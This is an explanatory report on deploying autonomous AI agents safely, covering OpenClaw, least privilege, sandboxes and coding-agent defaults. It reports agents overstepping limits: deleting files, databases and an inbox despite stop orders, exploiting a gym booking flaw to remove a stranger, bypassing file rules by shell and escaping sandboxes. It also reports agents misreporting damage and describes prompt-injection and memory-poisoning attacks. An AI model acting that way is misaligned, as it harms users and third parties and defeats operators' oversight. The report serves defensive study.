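# Running autonomous AI agents safely: the skills required and the conditions for deployment

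## Autonomous agents and the access they are given

An autonomous AI agent is a computer program in which an AI model pursues a task by taking many actions without a person directing each one. While a chatbot answers with text and leaves the person to act on it, an agent opens files, runs commands, sends messages and uses accounts itself. Six cyber security agencies from five countries list an agent's usual parts in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*: a large language model, tools, outside data sources, a memory and a planning procedure. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that such agents were growing popular with developers and IT workers by March 2026.

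The operator is the person or organisation that sets up an agent, decides what it can access and is accountable for what it does. This may be a whole department in a company or, at home, the person who installed the agent. Because the model chooses its actions as it runs, the operator cannot list them beforehand and must control the agent largely by limiting what it can access.

### One task, step by step

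Suppose a self-employed translator runs an agent on her laptop and sends it a chat message: sort this morning's mail and file the invoices.

The model has no direct access to her mailbox; it only takes in text and produces text. A second program around it, the harness, carries out its requests and applies any limits the operator has set. In OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, the harness first assigns the chat message to a session, which is a running conversation with its history. It then assembles the text that the model will receive. According to freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw*, this text includes a base prompt, a short list of available skills, some context files and any settings for that run. Most operators use a model that runs on a company's servers, so data already leaves the laptop at this point. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development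 Authority (IMDA) warns in *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026) that emails and files may go to the model's provider automatically, without the user's knowledge. The provider receives this morning's mail, which the task requires, along with whatever else the harness adds.

The model's first output is a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool ("list messages") and its settings ("unread, since midnight"). The harness checks the call against its rules and runs it with the translator's own mail login. The task requires fetching perhaps thirty messages, but the login typically gives access to every message she has kept, including old password-reset emails, and also allows sending and deleting.

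The harness then adds the text of those thirty messages to the model's input so that the model can pick out the invoices. Strangers wrote most of that text. The model receives it in the same form as the translator's request, as a sequence of words, and cannot reliably distinguish her instructions from a sentence in an email that looks like one.

The agent then makes the calls that save the attachments, for which access to one folder would be enough. OpenClaw's file tools can reach much further. OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions* explains that the setting that confines reading and writing to the agent's workspace is optional. If the agent can also run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), even that setting hardly matters, because a single command can copy or delete anything the account can access.

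Last, the agent reports that it has finished, which requires one message to one person. By default, an OpenClaw agent with the message tool can also post in other conversations and on other chat services, and its scheduling tool can create jobs that keep running after the task ends.

This cycle of tool call, execution and result repeats until the model replies in plain text instead of requesting another action. A dozen invoices might take fifty rounds, but the translator sees only the first and last messages. The surplus access goes unused in every successful run, so she can learn little from a month of good results about how much damage a bad run could do.

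### Why the agent has its user's rights

Personal computers mostly control access by account. When the translator starts a program, it runs under her account, and when it tries to open a file, the system checks whether she may open that file. With some exceptions, the system does not check whether the program needs the file. Malware has always exploited this gap, but the arrangement worked tolerably well for ordinary software, which does what its code specifies. A word processor could read her tax returns and saved passwords, but nothing in its code tells it to. In an agent, a model chooses each action during the task, partly based on text it has just read, so the agent could use access that an ordinary program would leave unused.

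IMDA notes that an OpenClaw agent inherits the privileges of the account that installed it and can open any file that account can. Turning on sandboxing prevents this by enforcing a boundary around the files, programs and network addresses the agent can use. Without it, the agent and anyone who takes it over can also read the credentials OpenClaw stores, including API keys (passwords for programs) and OAuth tokens (which let a program into an account without the account's password).

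Credentials let the agent reach beyond the laptop, to documents in a cloud account or the customer list in a sales system. OpenClaw can keep keys out of its configuration files, but its notes on secrets caution that this does not isolate the agent. If a key remains in plain text anywhere the agent has access, the agent can read it with a file tool or a shell command. OpenClaw also writes a transcript of each session to disk. These transcripts can contain pasted passwords, file contents and command output, and any program with access to the files can read them.

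An agent's access can also make misuse harder to detect. In one scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an intruder uses a procurement agent's broad rights to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because the intruder acted under a trusted identity, so the organisation is slow to notice.

### Errors, attacks and the size of the damage

Under least privilege, an old rule in security, an agent gets only the access its task needs, and only for as long as the task needs it. The six agencies give the example of a calendar bot that breaks this rule because it can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking.

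Blast radius is the most damage an agent could do with the access it holds, however unlikely that damage is. IMDA advises operators to run several narrow agents, such as one for scheduling and another for coding, instead of a single all-powerful one. An attacker who takes over the scheduling agent can then tamper with the calendar but not the code.

An agent can itself cause harm through overreach, which means acting beyond its task, with or without an attacker. TechSpot (2026) describes an Australian man who asked his OpenClaw agent to book a morning class at his gym. The agent exploited a weakness in the gym's reservation system to jump the queue, claiming places months further ahead than the rules permitted. Neither he nor an attacker had told it to hack anything. The agencies describe a related failure, specification gaming, in which an agent meets its goal as worded but defeats the purpose.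 Their example is an agent told to maximise a system's uptime that disables security updates because they force restarts. An agent can also misread a vague request.

An attacker can also steer an agent through prompt injection, which means planting instructions in content the agent reads. For example, a phishing email might tell an agent that monitors an inbox to download malware. In the translator's case, the email would probably look like an invoice.

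An injection can also take effect long after the agent reads it, because many agents keep a memory between sessions. IMDA describes an attack that uses two instructions, each of which looks harmless. The first is to gather all relevant data in one place whenever the agent prepares a financial report, and the second is to export any such collection to an external backup. When the operator asks for a financial report weeks later, the agent follows both remembered instructions and sends the data out, though the emails that carried them may no longer be in view.

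Errors and attacks call for different remedies. Clearer instructions and a more careful model make errors rarer, but they don't by themselves stop an attacker, who can also give the agent instructions. A filter for planted text would not have stopped the gym booking, which involved no planted text. Limiting the agent's access reduces the damage from both, even when nobody foresaw the particular error or attack.

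Limiting access also makes the agent less useful, which is the main difficulty. The researcher Shea-Blymyer told Fortune (2026) that the fundamental tension in such systems is that more access makes them both more interesting and more dangerous. *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally* (Rudolph, 2026), by the OpenClaw Foundation's community manager, shows how quickly access grows. Its example starts with an agent that watches one inbox for emails from the children's school and sends alerts to one chat. Then the operator's brother texts to ask which iPad the operator bought for their father, and the operator tells the agent to find the answer and send it. The agent now needs access to purchase receipts and permission to write to relatives in the operator's name. Each step is reasonable, but least privilege, which is easy to define for a fixed task, is hard to maintain for an assistant whose selling point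 is that its tasks keep changing.

### OpenClaw

OpenClaw illustrates this tension well because its developers publish their security assumptions in detail. The programmer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025. Binns (2026) describes it as one developer's "weekend project", and IMDA adds that it had no extensive security testing before release. It was called Clawd until Anthropic's lawyers objected to the pun on Claude, then Moltbot, and finally OpenClaw. Willison (2026) counted 600 contributors and 196,000 stars (a kind of bookmark) on the code-sharing site GitHub in under three months.

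The operator installs the agent on a computer and talks to it through WhatsApp, Telegram, Discord or Slack. A central process, the Gateway, holds the chat connections, settings and credentials, and passes messages to the model the operator has chosen. Downloadable add-ons called skills let the agent do new tasks, but some have carried malware.

By late April 2026, IMDA reports, the tracking service OpenCVE listed more than 400 CVEs (public records of individual vulnerabilities) for OpenClaw. Over 100 were rated "high" severity and over 10 "critical", the grade for flaws that could let a remote attacker take full control without logging in. The exact total is uncertain. WatchStack had indexed 992 by mid-June, while Radical Notion puts the figure at 680. Both show none in the US government's catalogue of flaws confirmed to have been used in attacks. This is mildly reassuring, though attackers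 may have used flaws that are not in the catalogue. Such counts also rise as more people look for flaws, and a great many people were examining OpenClaw.

The counts leave out much of the risk from prompt injection. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* states that reports of prompt injection are closed without action unless the attack also gets past a policy, a login or a sandbox. This is a defensible policy for a bug tracker, since no patch to the harness will stop a model from following malicious instructions in an email. But it means that a fully patched OpenClaw with no open CVEs could still send the translator's files to a stranger.

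OpenClaw's defaults show a similar split between who may talk to the agent and what it may do once it has a task. OpenClaw's *Security* now says that the software ships with "conservative defaults", which is a fair description of the limits on who may talk to the agent. On a normal installation, the Gateway accepts connections only from the same computer, most chat channels answer an unknown sender with a pairing code, and group chats must be on an allow list. IMDA called the configuration "permissive by default" in May 2026, and this fits what the agent may do. Sandboxing is off, as OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* states, and commands run on the operator's own machine without approval prompts. The developers say this is intentional because the product serves one trusted operator. However, a pairing code only stops a stranger from messaging the agent directly, and the agent will still read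 a stranger's email when it sorts the operator's inbox. The developers tell operators to assume that attackers can manipulate the model and to limit the damage this could cause, but the default settings leave that work to the operator.

Version 2.0, released on 30 August 2026, a month after the project moved to a non-profit foundation, improved a good deal. It keeps passwords that the agent requests out of the chat history and shows where a plugin comes from before installation, TechSpot reports, but sandboxing stayed off. The release also included fixes from an audit by the security firm Trail of Bits, which confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, two of them high severity and none critical. The project fixed all the actionable ones, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), a summary of the project's own post. One recurring fault was that permissions failed to carry over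 correctly when a request ran through several steps, which matters because the program is built to work that way.

ClawBeat's *I Tested OpenClaw's Security Boundaries* (2026) reports that in a hands-on test in October, an agent on a later version read, changed and deleted files outside its workspace. The account is second-hand and covers only one tester using one small model, but the result is what one would expect from the documented defaults.

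Version 2.0 is also easier to start. Rudolph writes that the team cut or simplified much of the configuration and moved the rest out of the initial setup, so a newcomer can have a working agent before seeing the settings that would restrict it. IMDA, by contrast, had asked that users accept the risks of broad access deliberately, not because they overlooked a default.

Rivals such as ChatGPT Work and Claude Cowork have since adopted much of OpenClaw's design, so the translator has a choice of tools. Whichever she picks, she has to work out whether she can run it, how to contain it, and what to keep it away from altogether.

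## How agents lose, change or leak data

Before setting limits, the translator would benefit from knowing what has gone wrong for other people. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) made the first systematic study of how agents damage or leak files on their users' computers. They collected 290 public reports and worked out what happened in each and why. Most of the reports were about coding agents, which write and test software.

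### Where the reports came from

The reports run from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 were GitHub issues (public bug reports), 31 came from social media, 25 from product forums, 18 from blog posts and 11 from the US National Vulnerability Database. They concern 13 harnesses, most often Claude Code (97 reports), Codex (61) and Cursor (37). These counts are weak evidence of which product is safest, because a harness with more users will produce more reports at the same rate of failure. The researchers excluded duplicates and cases where the user explicitly asked for the destructive action.

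They classed 158 of the 290 reports as incidents, meaning confirmed harm, and 49 as exploits, meaning someone had demonstrated a working attack. The other 83 were weaknesses, which are flaws that nobody had yet shown to cause damage. The damage figures cover only the 207 incidents and exploits, and each percentage leaves out reports that lack the relevant detail. The counts of causes cover all 290 reports.

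The researchers first read 100 of the bug reports by hand and defined their categories from those. An AI agent then labelled all 290, so they could compare its labels with their own on the first 100. They reviewed its output and refined the definitions over several rounds. The agent was the first to label most of the reports, so small gaps between categories probably mean little.

### What happened to the files

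Overwriting was the most common damage, at 44% of cases. Agents replaced source code with placeholders, emptied files or overwrote real data with invented data. Deletion made up 39%, and in the worst cases agents wiped a whole drive or a home directory, the folder that holds a user's personal files. The remaining 17% were leaks of secrets such as API keys and keys for logging in to other machines.

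In 42% of cases, the agent caused harm outside its assigned project folder. The harm affected system files in 15% of cases, the user's other files in 14% and secrets in 13%. Operators cannot simply forbid agents to leave the folder, because ordinary work often requires it. Programs read settings from the home directory, for example, and installers write to shared locations. One agent corrupted a program's settings file while installing an add-on, then deleted the file along with every stored token. Another agent, trying to fix one missing file, removed the whole set of programming tools that the file belonged to.

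In roughly four out of five cases where a report shows how the agent reacted, an operator who relied on the agent's messages would not have learned of the damage. In 68% of cases, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened, and one agent wrote "No problems occurred" just after erasing a file. In another 11%, the agent gave a false account, for example by inventing test results or recovery steps. In the remaining 21%, it recognised the harm and apologised.

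Among affected users, 83% noticed the problem at once, 10% noticed later and 8% never did. The 83% is probably too high, because people seldom report a loss they haven't noticed. Security researchers reported the cases that users never noticed, which typically involved credentials leaving the machine silently.

About 40% of the losses with a known outcome were not fully recoverable. In 23% everything was lost for good, often because no backup existed, and in 17% some of the data was, such as work the user had not yet saved to the project's version history. Another 29% took substantial effort to repair, and 31% were easy to repair. The true share of permanent losses is probably lower, because someone who restores a file in a minute has little reason to post about it. Even so, the figure gives little reason to rely on undoing mistakes later, especially as an agent may be able to reach the backups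 too. In April 2026, after the period covered by the study's data, a Cursor agent at the small software company PocketOS deleted the live database and its backups with a single call to the cloud provider. The deletion took nine seconds, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the agent had found the API token in an unrelated file.

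### What caused the damage

Zhong and colleagues traced causes to the model in 168 reports, to the harness in 218 and to the user's review of the agent's actions in 105. These counts add up to more than 290 because one report can have several causes. For example, a model might try to delete the wrong folder, the harness might fail to block the deletion, and the user might have switched off approval prompts. The categories in the table overlap in the same way.

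| Source of the failure | What went wrong | Reports | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | It pursued the wrong goal | 76 | An agent told to archive files deleted them |
| Model | It went beyond the scope of the task | 50 | An agent told to delete only the files it had created deleted all the project's code |
| Model | It used a tool incorrectly | 27 | An agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the home directory, which has the same symbol as its shorthand |
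| Model | It ignored an instruction | 38 | An agent explained that it tended to "skip the step of checking the rules" |
| Model | It no longer had the instruction | 28 | In a long session, the harness shortened the history and dropped the user's rule |
| Model | It followed planted instructions | 21 | Text on a web page led an agent to leak secrets |
| Harness | Its file rules did not cover shell commands | 77 | The harness refused to open a file, and the agent read it with a shell command |
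| Harness | Its filter checked a command's wording, not its effect | 52 | A block on the usual delete command left other ways to delete |
| Harness | Its sandbox fitted the work badly | 41 | The sandbox stopped a project from building |
| Harness | Its fixed policy was too loose or too strict | 130 | A user turned off delete protection to clear duplicates, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project |
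| User | They let every action run without a prompt | 80 | Users chose "YOLO mode" to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session |
| User | They approved a prompt that did not show the effect | 31 | A routine-looking request to run a setup script allowed whatever code the script contained |

The harness accounts for the most reports, probably partly because of how the researchers gathered them. Users file GitHub issues to complain to a harness's developers, and a report of a weakness usually describes a gap in the harness. The large count shows that harness protections have many known gaps, but not that harnesses do more damage than models. An operator should not assume that a rule in the settings covers every way of doing what it forbids.

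In many of the failures, the text of a command doesn't reveal what it will do to the files. The researchers give the example of an agent that builds a program containing a malicious component. The user approves a request to run an ordinary build command. During the build, the component reads the user's login key and changes the settings of the command line. Neither the user nor the agent sees this happen, so reading the request more carefully would not have helped. The researchers also built YoloFS, a file system that records such changes and holds them back until the user accepts them.

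### Why only 21 reports involve prompt injection

Only 21 of the 290 reports, about 7%, involve prompt injection, so even a perfect defence against it would not have affected the other 269.

The reports do not show that prompt injection is a small risk. They are not a random sample of agent sessions, and nobody knows how many sessions ran without trouble, so the share of reports that involve prompt injection cannot be turned into a probability. Public reports also miss successful attacks that nobody notices. Copying a password is harder to notice than deleting a folder because it leaves everything in place.

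The risk of injection also depends on the kind of agent. Coding agents spend much of their time on the user's own files, although attackers have planted instructions in project files and GitHub issues. The translator's agent reads mail from strangers every morning, which gives attackers many more chances. Injection can also do more harm than an accidental deletion, since some of the injections in the study gave the attacker lasting access to the machine. For an agent that handles email, the 7% is best read as a minimum share from a different kind of work, and it doesn't justify leaving injection out of the plan.

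### The deleted inbox

The study covers files on the user's own computer, but agents also overreach in online accounts. A well-known example from February 2026 shows one way an instruction can fail. It happened to Summer Yue, whom Fortune (2026) describes as Meta's director of "superintelligence alignment and safety research".

Yue ran an OpenClaw agent on a Mac mini and messaged it from her phone. In posts reproduced by Willison (2026), she says she asked it to check her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was far larger and triggered compaction. When a session grows too long for the model to take in at once, the harness replaces the older part with a summary. Yue concluded that her instruction was lost in this step, which would have left the model with the task of clearing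 the inbox but not the condition that it wait for her approval.

Her screenshot shows that she asked the agent what it was doing at 6:00 pm, told it not to do that at 6:01, told it to stop at 6:02, and wrote "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands, including one with a note about trashing everything older than 15 February that was not on a keep list. She stopped it by running to the Mac mini. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, puts the loss at hundreds of emails. Some may have been recoverable, since Gmail normally keeps trashed messages for 30 days.

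It is unclear whether the harness held her messages back while the commands ran or the model received them and carried on. Either way, her messages could stop the agent only if the model acted on them. Shutting down the program on the computer does not depend on the model, which is why she had to get to the machine. Anyone who controls an agent from a phone needs a way to shut the program down remotely.

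Afterwards the agent apologised and promised that it would not happen again, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. The promise was no more reliable than the original instruction, because it was also text in a session and the next compaction could remove it.

### The gym waiting list

An AI agent belonging to Andrew Bird, an Australian who runs an AI document company in Melbourne, booked gym classes months ahead and later harmed another customer. The story became news in August 2026, but SigmaLive's *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*, a repost of a BBC report, dates the events to April.

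Bird was fourth on the waiting list for a class and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. The agent replied that the gym's booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation, and that it had tested this by removing the person in first place, which moved Bird up to third. He told it to undo the change, but it could not. According to The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*, the gym's server did check identity when someone made a booking or joined a list, and refused any request on another person's behalf. Nobody seems to have told the stranger, who would have to rejoin at the end of the list.

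Accounts differ on the order of events. The Next Web writes that the agent cancelled the stranger's place before Bird asked about the list. Bird's question comes first in Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), in the Australian Computer Society's Information Age, and in the passage from the original ABC News report quoted in *AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026). This order is more likely, and it gives Bird a somewhat larger part in what happened. The security researcher Florian Roth has argued that the gym offered no legitimate way to jump the queue, so Bird's request pointed the agent towards a loophole. That criticism is fair, but Bird only asked whether jumping the queue was possible. He didn't order it or ask for anyone's removal. A human assistant would probably have answered that it could be done only by cancelling someone else's place, and waited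 for instructions.

There are also reasons to be cautious about the story, which rests on Bird's account and on messages from the agent. Bird works in the industry that sells such tools. He has deleted his post and declined to speak to the BBC, and the gym's software supplier would not discuss the matter. His post, *When my AI agent hacked my gym, Mythos stopped feeling theoretical*, mentions the power to cancel other members' places but does not describe the removal of a particular person. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1642* uses the word "reportedly". The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) responded to the news with advice to the public, but it cited the ABC report and did not independently confirm the events. The events are technically ordinary and quite believable, but the case is better as an illustration than as proof.

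This is an unusually clear illustration because the same agent met both a missing limit and an enforced one within minutes. The server made no check when the agent did the harm, so only the agent's own judgement protected the stranger. When the agent then tried to repair the harm, the server checked its identity and blocked it. Bird could not have fixed the server, but he could have given the agent a tool that only made bookings, or required his approval for every cancellation.

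### Instructions and enforced limits

An instruction such as "confirm before acting" works only if it is still in the model's input when the model chooses an action, and if the model follows it. An enforced limit is a check by a program outside the model, such as the harness, the operating system or an online service's server, which refuses a forbidden action whatever the model requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) draws this distinction from Yue's case, noting that an instruction in ordinary language is not necessarily an enforced boundary.

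The 290 reports support the point more firmly than either story does. In 56 of them, the model did not follow an explicit instruction from the user because it ignored the instruction, had lost it, or both. We can't tell from the reports how often instructions work, but presumably they work most of the time, or few people would use agents. Newer models may also follow them more reliably. But as Zhong and colleagues point out, even a better model cannot follow an instruction that is no longer in its input. A harness could restore the user's rules after every compaction, which would have helped Yue, but it would not stop models from ignoring instructions they still have or prevent planted text from overriding those instructions.

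Instructions are still worth writing because a program can check only what someone has defined precisely, and no harness has a setting for "don't cheat". After the gym story, the technology journalist Graham Barlow began adding a line to all his prompts that tells the agent to use only the options open to an ordinary user and to ask before doing anything irreversible. The first instruction would be very hard to enforce any other way, and it might well have prevented the cancellation. The second is close to what Yue had told her agent, and there a harness can do better than an instruction by refusing to run a deletion until the operator approves it.

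If the translator tells her agent never to delete mail but gives it a login that can, one bad decision by the model can delete her whole mailbox. With a read-only login, the same decision would produce an error message. That login protects her mail only if the agent has no other way into the mailbox, such as a second password in a file or a browser in which she is already logged in. In the 77 reports where a shell command got round the rules on files, the user's limit looked enforced but covered only one route to the files.

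## Sandboxes for files and programs

Shell commands can bypass a harness's file rules because the harness checks only its own file tools. A sandbox moves the check to the operating system, which applies the same limits to every program that tries to open a file. Most coding agents offer a sandbox and two weaker guardrails: policies on the built-in tools and filters on the text of commands.

### Tool policies and command filters

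When the model calls a built-in file tool, the harness can check the file's path and allow the call, refuse it or ask the user. Zhong and colleagues compared the default policies of six coding agents and found little agreement. For files outside the project folder, Gemini CLI and VS Code's Copilot refused access, Claude Code and OpenCode asked the user, and Cursor allowed it.

When an agent runs a shell command, the harness only passes the command's text to the shell, and any program the shell starts can open files without going through the harness. Removing the shell is rarely practical, because a coding agent needs it to install packages, build the project and run tests. Some developers even prefer agents whose only tool is the shell.

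Most harnesses compare each shell command with a list of patterns before running it. Zhong and colleagues counted about 150 such rules in Claude Code and about 120 each in Codex and Copilot. Even a long list matches only the wording of a command, although the harm depends on what the command does.

Many commands have the same effect. To prevent deletion, a user would have to block the usual delete command, `unlink`, the delete option of a search program, Python's delete function, and every other program that can remove a file. The effect of a command can also change, since the agent may have rewritten a setup script just before asking to run it.

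Rules that allow commands have the same weakness, since a rule that allows everything starting with `python` allows almost anything. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that Claude Code suspends such rules when a separate model takes over approvals, and that its list of these rules is incomplete. VS Code's *Manage approvals and permissions* calls the automatic approval of commands "a best-effort convenience, not a security boundary". One limitation it lists is that VS Code analyses zsh and fish commands with a grammar written for bash.

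Filters can't guarantee that a file is safe, but they are still worth having against accidents, because a confused agent will often type the obvious delete command and the filter will catch it.

### Levels of isolation

The lightest sandbox is a set of operating-system rules that restrict one running program and everything it starts. On Linux, Landlock lets a program give up access to files before it runs the agent's command. The program can add restrictions later but can never remove them. Bubblewrap gives the command a private view of the file system, and the command cannot access any folder left out of that view. On Macs, Seatbelt limits a program to the operations permitted in a written profile. Apple deprecated Seatbelt in 2016, but Chrome still depends on it, according to Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland's *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, which describes Cursor's sandbox.

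These rules typically block writing outside the project folder. A Mac needs no extra software to enforce them, and commands start without a noticeable delay. However, the command shares nearly everything else with the host, including the user's account, and can usually read the user's files. Anthropic states that sandboxed commands in Claude Code can by default read almost the whole computer, including credential files. Some tools also stop working, including Docker and most database drivers, and on a Mac, logging in to a code server with a key file fails.

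Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only shell commands. The file tools and MCP servers (separate programs that give the agent extra tools) run outside it, so Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* describes the sandbox as insufficient for unattended work. Anthropic also publishes a program that applies the same kind of rules to the whole harness, but it is still a research preview.

A container gives the agent its own files, list of running programs and network settings. The user's home folder is absent unless the operator mounts it, or makes it available inside the container. This is a better starting point than a process sandbox, where the operator has to identify every folder worth hiding. But someone has to install Docker or a similar program and prepare an image with all the tools the project needs. Anthropic rates the effort as medium for a ready-made container and up to high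 for a custom one. Containers also run only Linux programs, which is why Cursor's developers rejected them on Macs. Anything the operator puts inside the container is still exposed. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* warns that if Codex runs in a container with its own sandbox off, a malicious project can steal anything there, including Codex's credentials.

A virtual machine provides stronger isolation than a container or process sandbox because it has its own kernel, the central part of an operating system that controls memory, files and devices for every program. Programs in a container or process sandbox send their requests straight to the host's kernel. That kernel also keeps them apart from the rest of the computer, so a serious flaw in it could expose everything. Programs in a virtual machine send their requests to the machine's own kernel, which runs on simulated hardware provided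 by a program called a hypervisor. An attacker who took over the inner kernel would still need a flaw in the hypervisor to reach the host.

Virtual machines take longer to start and use more memory, so Cursor ruled them out on Macs. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes other problems with using them in Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. The first version ran the whole agent inside a virtual machine, and any failure at start-up made the product unusable. Anthropic then moved the part that talks to the user outside and kept code execution inside. It also moved local MCP servers out, partly because some had to work with programs on the host. Companies complained that their security software could not monitor the agent inside the virtual machine. Virtual machines now take individuals somewhat less effort to use, because Docker offers a free product that runs an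 agent in a small one.

The last level is a separate computer, either a spare device or a rented machine in the cloud. An agent there cannot reach files on the main computer unless the operator copies or shares them. A spare device costs money and needs its own updates. A cloud session run by Anthropic needs almost no set-up beyond a subscription and, for most projects, a connected GitHub account. However, the project's files are then stored on Anthropic's servers. None of these levels changes what the model's provider receives.

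Singapore's IMDA recommends this last level for OpenClaw, and advises people not to install it on a main work or personal device that holds sensitive data. It warns that basic containers or virtual machines may not isolate the agent enough on their own, because containers share the host's kernel and programs can escape from them. This is a good argument against containers but not against virtual machines, which don't share the kernel. The warning still holds for virtual machines because if the operator mounts the home folder, leaves the network open and logs in with personal passwords, the agent can do most of the damage it could have done without the virtual machine. IMDA suggests adding limits on outbound traffic, separate identities for the agent and a log of its actions, which fits this reading.

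Running an agent on a separate computer leaves the same gap. Summer Yue's agent ran on a Mac mini but had a login to her real mailbox, so a file sandbox would not have protected her emails.

Which folders an agent can access probably matters more than the level of isolation for limiting ordinary mistakes, because an agent that misreads a request isn't looking for flaws in the kernel. This may become less true as models improve. Anthropic has seen its own models escape a sandbox to complete a task, with no attacker involved. A virtual machine or a separate computer is worth the extra effort for an agent that runs unknown code or reads text from strangers without supervision.

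### A coding agent confined to one folder

Suppose the translator has a coding agent build a small invoicing website in a folder on her laptop. A key file elsewhere on the laptop logs her in to her web host. She wants the agent to write only in the website's folder and never to see the key. A sample configuration in OpenAI's *Permissions* comes close to this. It lets Codex write in the project folders and read only the system files that common developer tools need, and it stops Codex from opening any file ending in `.env`, where programs often store passwords.

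*The agent edits a page of the website.* The change needs no approval, since the file is in the permitted folder. Even in that folder, Codex and Claude Code both block changes to their own settings and to the scripts that Git, the version-control program, runs automatically, because those changes could later take effect outside the sandbox.

*It looks for the key.* The operating system returns an error, whether the request comes from a shell command, a script the agent wrote or a program that the script started. It does so only because the translator's settings block access to the key. Claude Code's default sandbox settings would let the command read it. She would also need a separate rule for Claude Code's built-in file tool, which runs outside the sandbox.

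UT Austin's *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta* uses a teaching example to compare sandboxes with other safeguards. An attacker hides a code comment that tells the agent to upload the user's key. A backup doesn't help, because restoring files cannot undo the upload. An approval prompt helps if the user reads the command closely. A file sandbox stops the agent from reading the key, and a network sandbox stops it from uploading the key.

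*It installs a package.* The agent can save the package's files in the project folder, but the download needs the network, so the harness either asks the translator to approve the address or blocks the download. If she approves, the package's installer runs under the agent's limits, as OpenAI's *Sandbox* confirms for package managers in Codex, and it cannot read the key either. The package stays in the folder after the session. When she later starts the website from an ordinary terminal, the package runs with all her permissions, so she still has to decide whether she trusts what the agent installed.

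*The agent deletes the project.* The sandbox allows this, because permission to write in a folder normally includes permission to delete its contents. Codex makes the folder that holds Git's history read-only, so the user could restore every version she had committed but would lose any uncommitted work. Claude Cowork can mount a folder so that the agent can change files but not delete them, though it could presumably still overwrite a file with nonsense.

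*It runs a test that needs a database.* The database is running on the laptop, outside the sandbox, so the test cannot connect to it. In Claude Code on Linux, no setting allows only this connection, so the user has to run the whole command outside the sandbox, with no limits on files or network. On a Mac, one setting allows the connection, but it also allows connections to every other service on the machine. It would be safer for the agent to start a test database inside the sandbox, or for the translator to run this one test herself. However, the harness will probably offer to rerun the test without the sandbox.

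### Default settings in the main coding agents

The table starts from Zhong and colleagues' comparison, with changes from the makers' later documentation. The entry for OpenCode comes from the study.

| Coding agent | Sandbox by default | Method on Linux | Other points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Off | Bubblewrap | Unavailable on Windows, except inside WSL2, a Linux system that runs within Windows |
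| Codex | On | Bubblewrap (Landlock in the study) | Recommends read-only mode for folders without version control |
| Cursor | On | Landlock, with Bubblewrap as a substitute | Needs WSL2 on Windows |
| Gemini CLI | Off | Docker or another container program | Can use Seatbelt on a Mac |
| VS Code's Copilot | Optional | Bubblewrap | Still in preview, and experimental on Windows |
| OpenCode | None | None | Has ten filter rules for shell commands |

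The code editor Zed now runs its built-in agent's commands in a sandbox by default. GitHub Copilot's command-line version also has a sandbox, but the user has to turn it on.

When its sandbox is off, Claude Code still asks before it runs most commands, so the user has to catch what the sandbox would otherwise block. The default sandbox settings in Cursor, Gemini CLI and Copilot mostly guard against damage to files outside the project, and can leave secrets exposed. Cursor's *Terminal* describes a sandbox that confines writing to the workspace but lets commands read the rest of the file system. Gemini CLI's default Mac profile also allows broad reading, and leaves the network open. In Copilot, turning the sandbox on does not by itself block outbound traffic, according to VS Code's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents*. An operator who is worried about leaks has to specify which folders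 to hide.

The products also differ in what they do when the sandbox cannot start, for example because a Linux package is missing. Codex shows a warning. Cursor goes back to asking for approval before each command. Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox, unless the user has set it to stop instead. A user who has switched the sandbox on should therefore check that it is working.

### Fewer prompts, and the offer to leave the sandbox

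Sandboxes reduce interruptions, and this may persuade more developers to use them than the added security does. Anthropic reports that its sandbox cut permission prompts in Claude Code by 84%. At Cursor, Betts and colleagues found that sandboxed agents stopped 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. Both companies measured their own products, and neither explains how it made the comparison. Both report a large reduction, but the figures don't show which sandbox is better because one company counted prompts and the other counted stops.

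The prompts disappear because the harness no longer asks for approval of commands that stay inside the boundary. In Claude Code's automatic setting, a sandboxed shell command can change project files without a prompt, even in the mode where the built-in editing tool would ask first. Turning on the sandbox therefore increases protection outside the project folder but reduces supervision inside it. This is a good trade only if everything in the folder has a copy elsewhere.

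Many of the remaining prompts are requests to run a command outside the sandbox. When a command fails inside the sandbox, the model in Claude Code can ask to rerun it with the sandbox off, and in manual mode the user has to approve. Cursor lets the user skip the command, run it once without restrictions, or add it to a list of commands that always run unrestricted.

Some such exit is hard to avoid, since nobody can predict every file that a task will need. But the offer comes at a bad moment, when the work has stopped and the user wants it to continue. The prompt shows only the text of a command, and the rerun removes every limit even though the command may have needed only one more folder. In Claude Code, a rule that allows a command also approves its rerun outside the sandbox without a prompt, so a user who set up the rule to avoid prompts may not notice that the command ran outside the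 sandbox.

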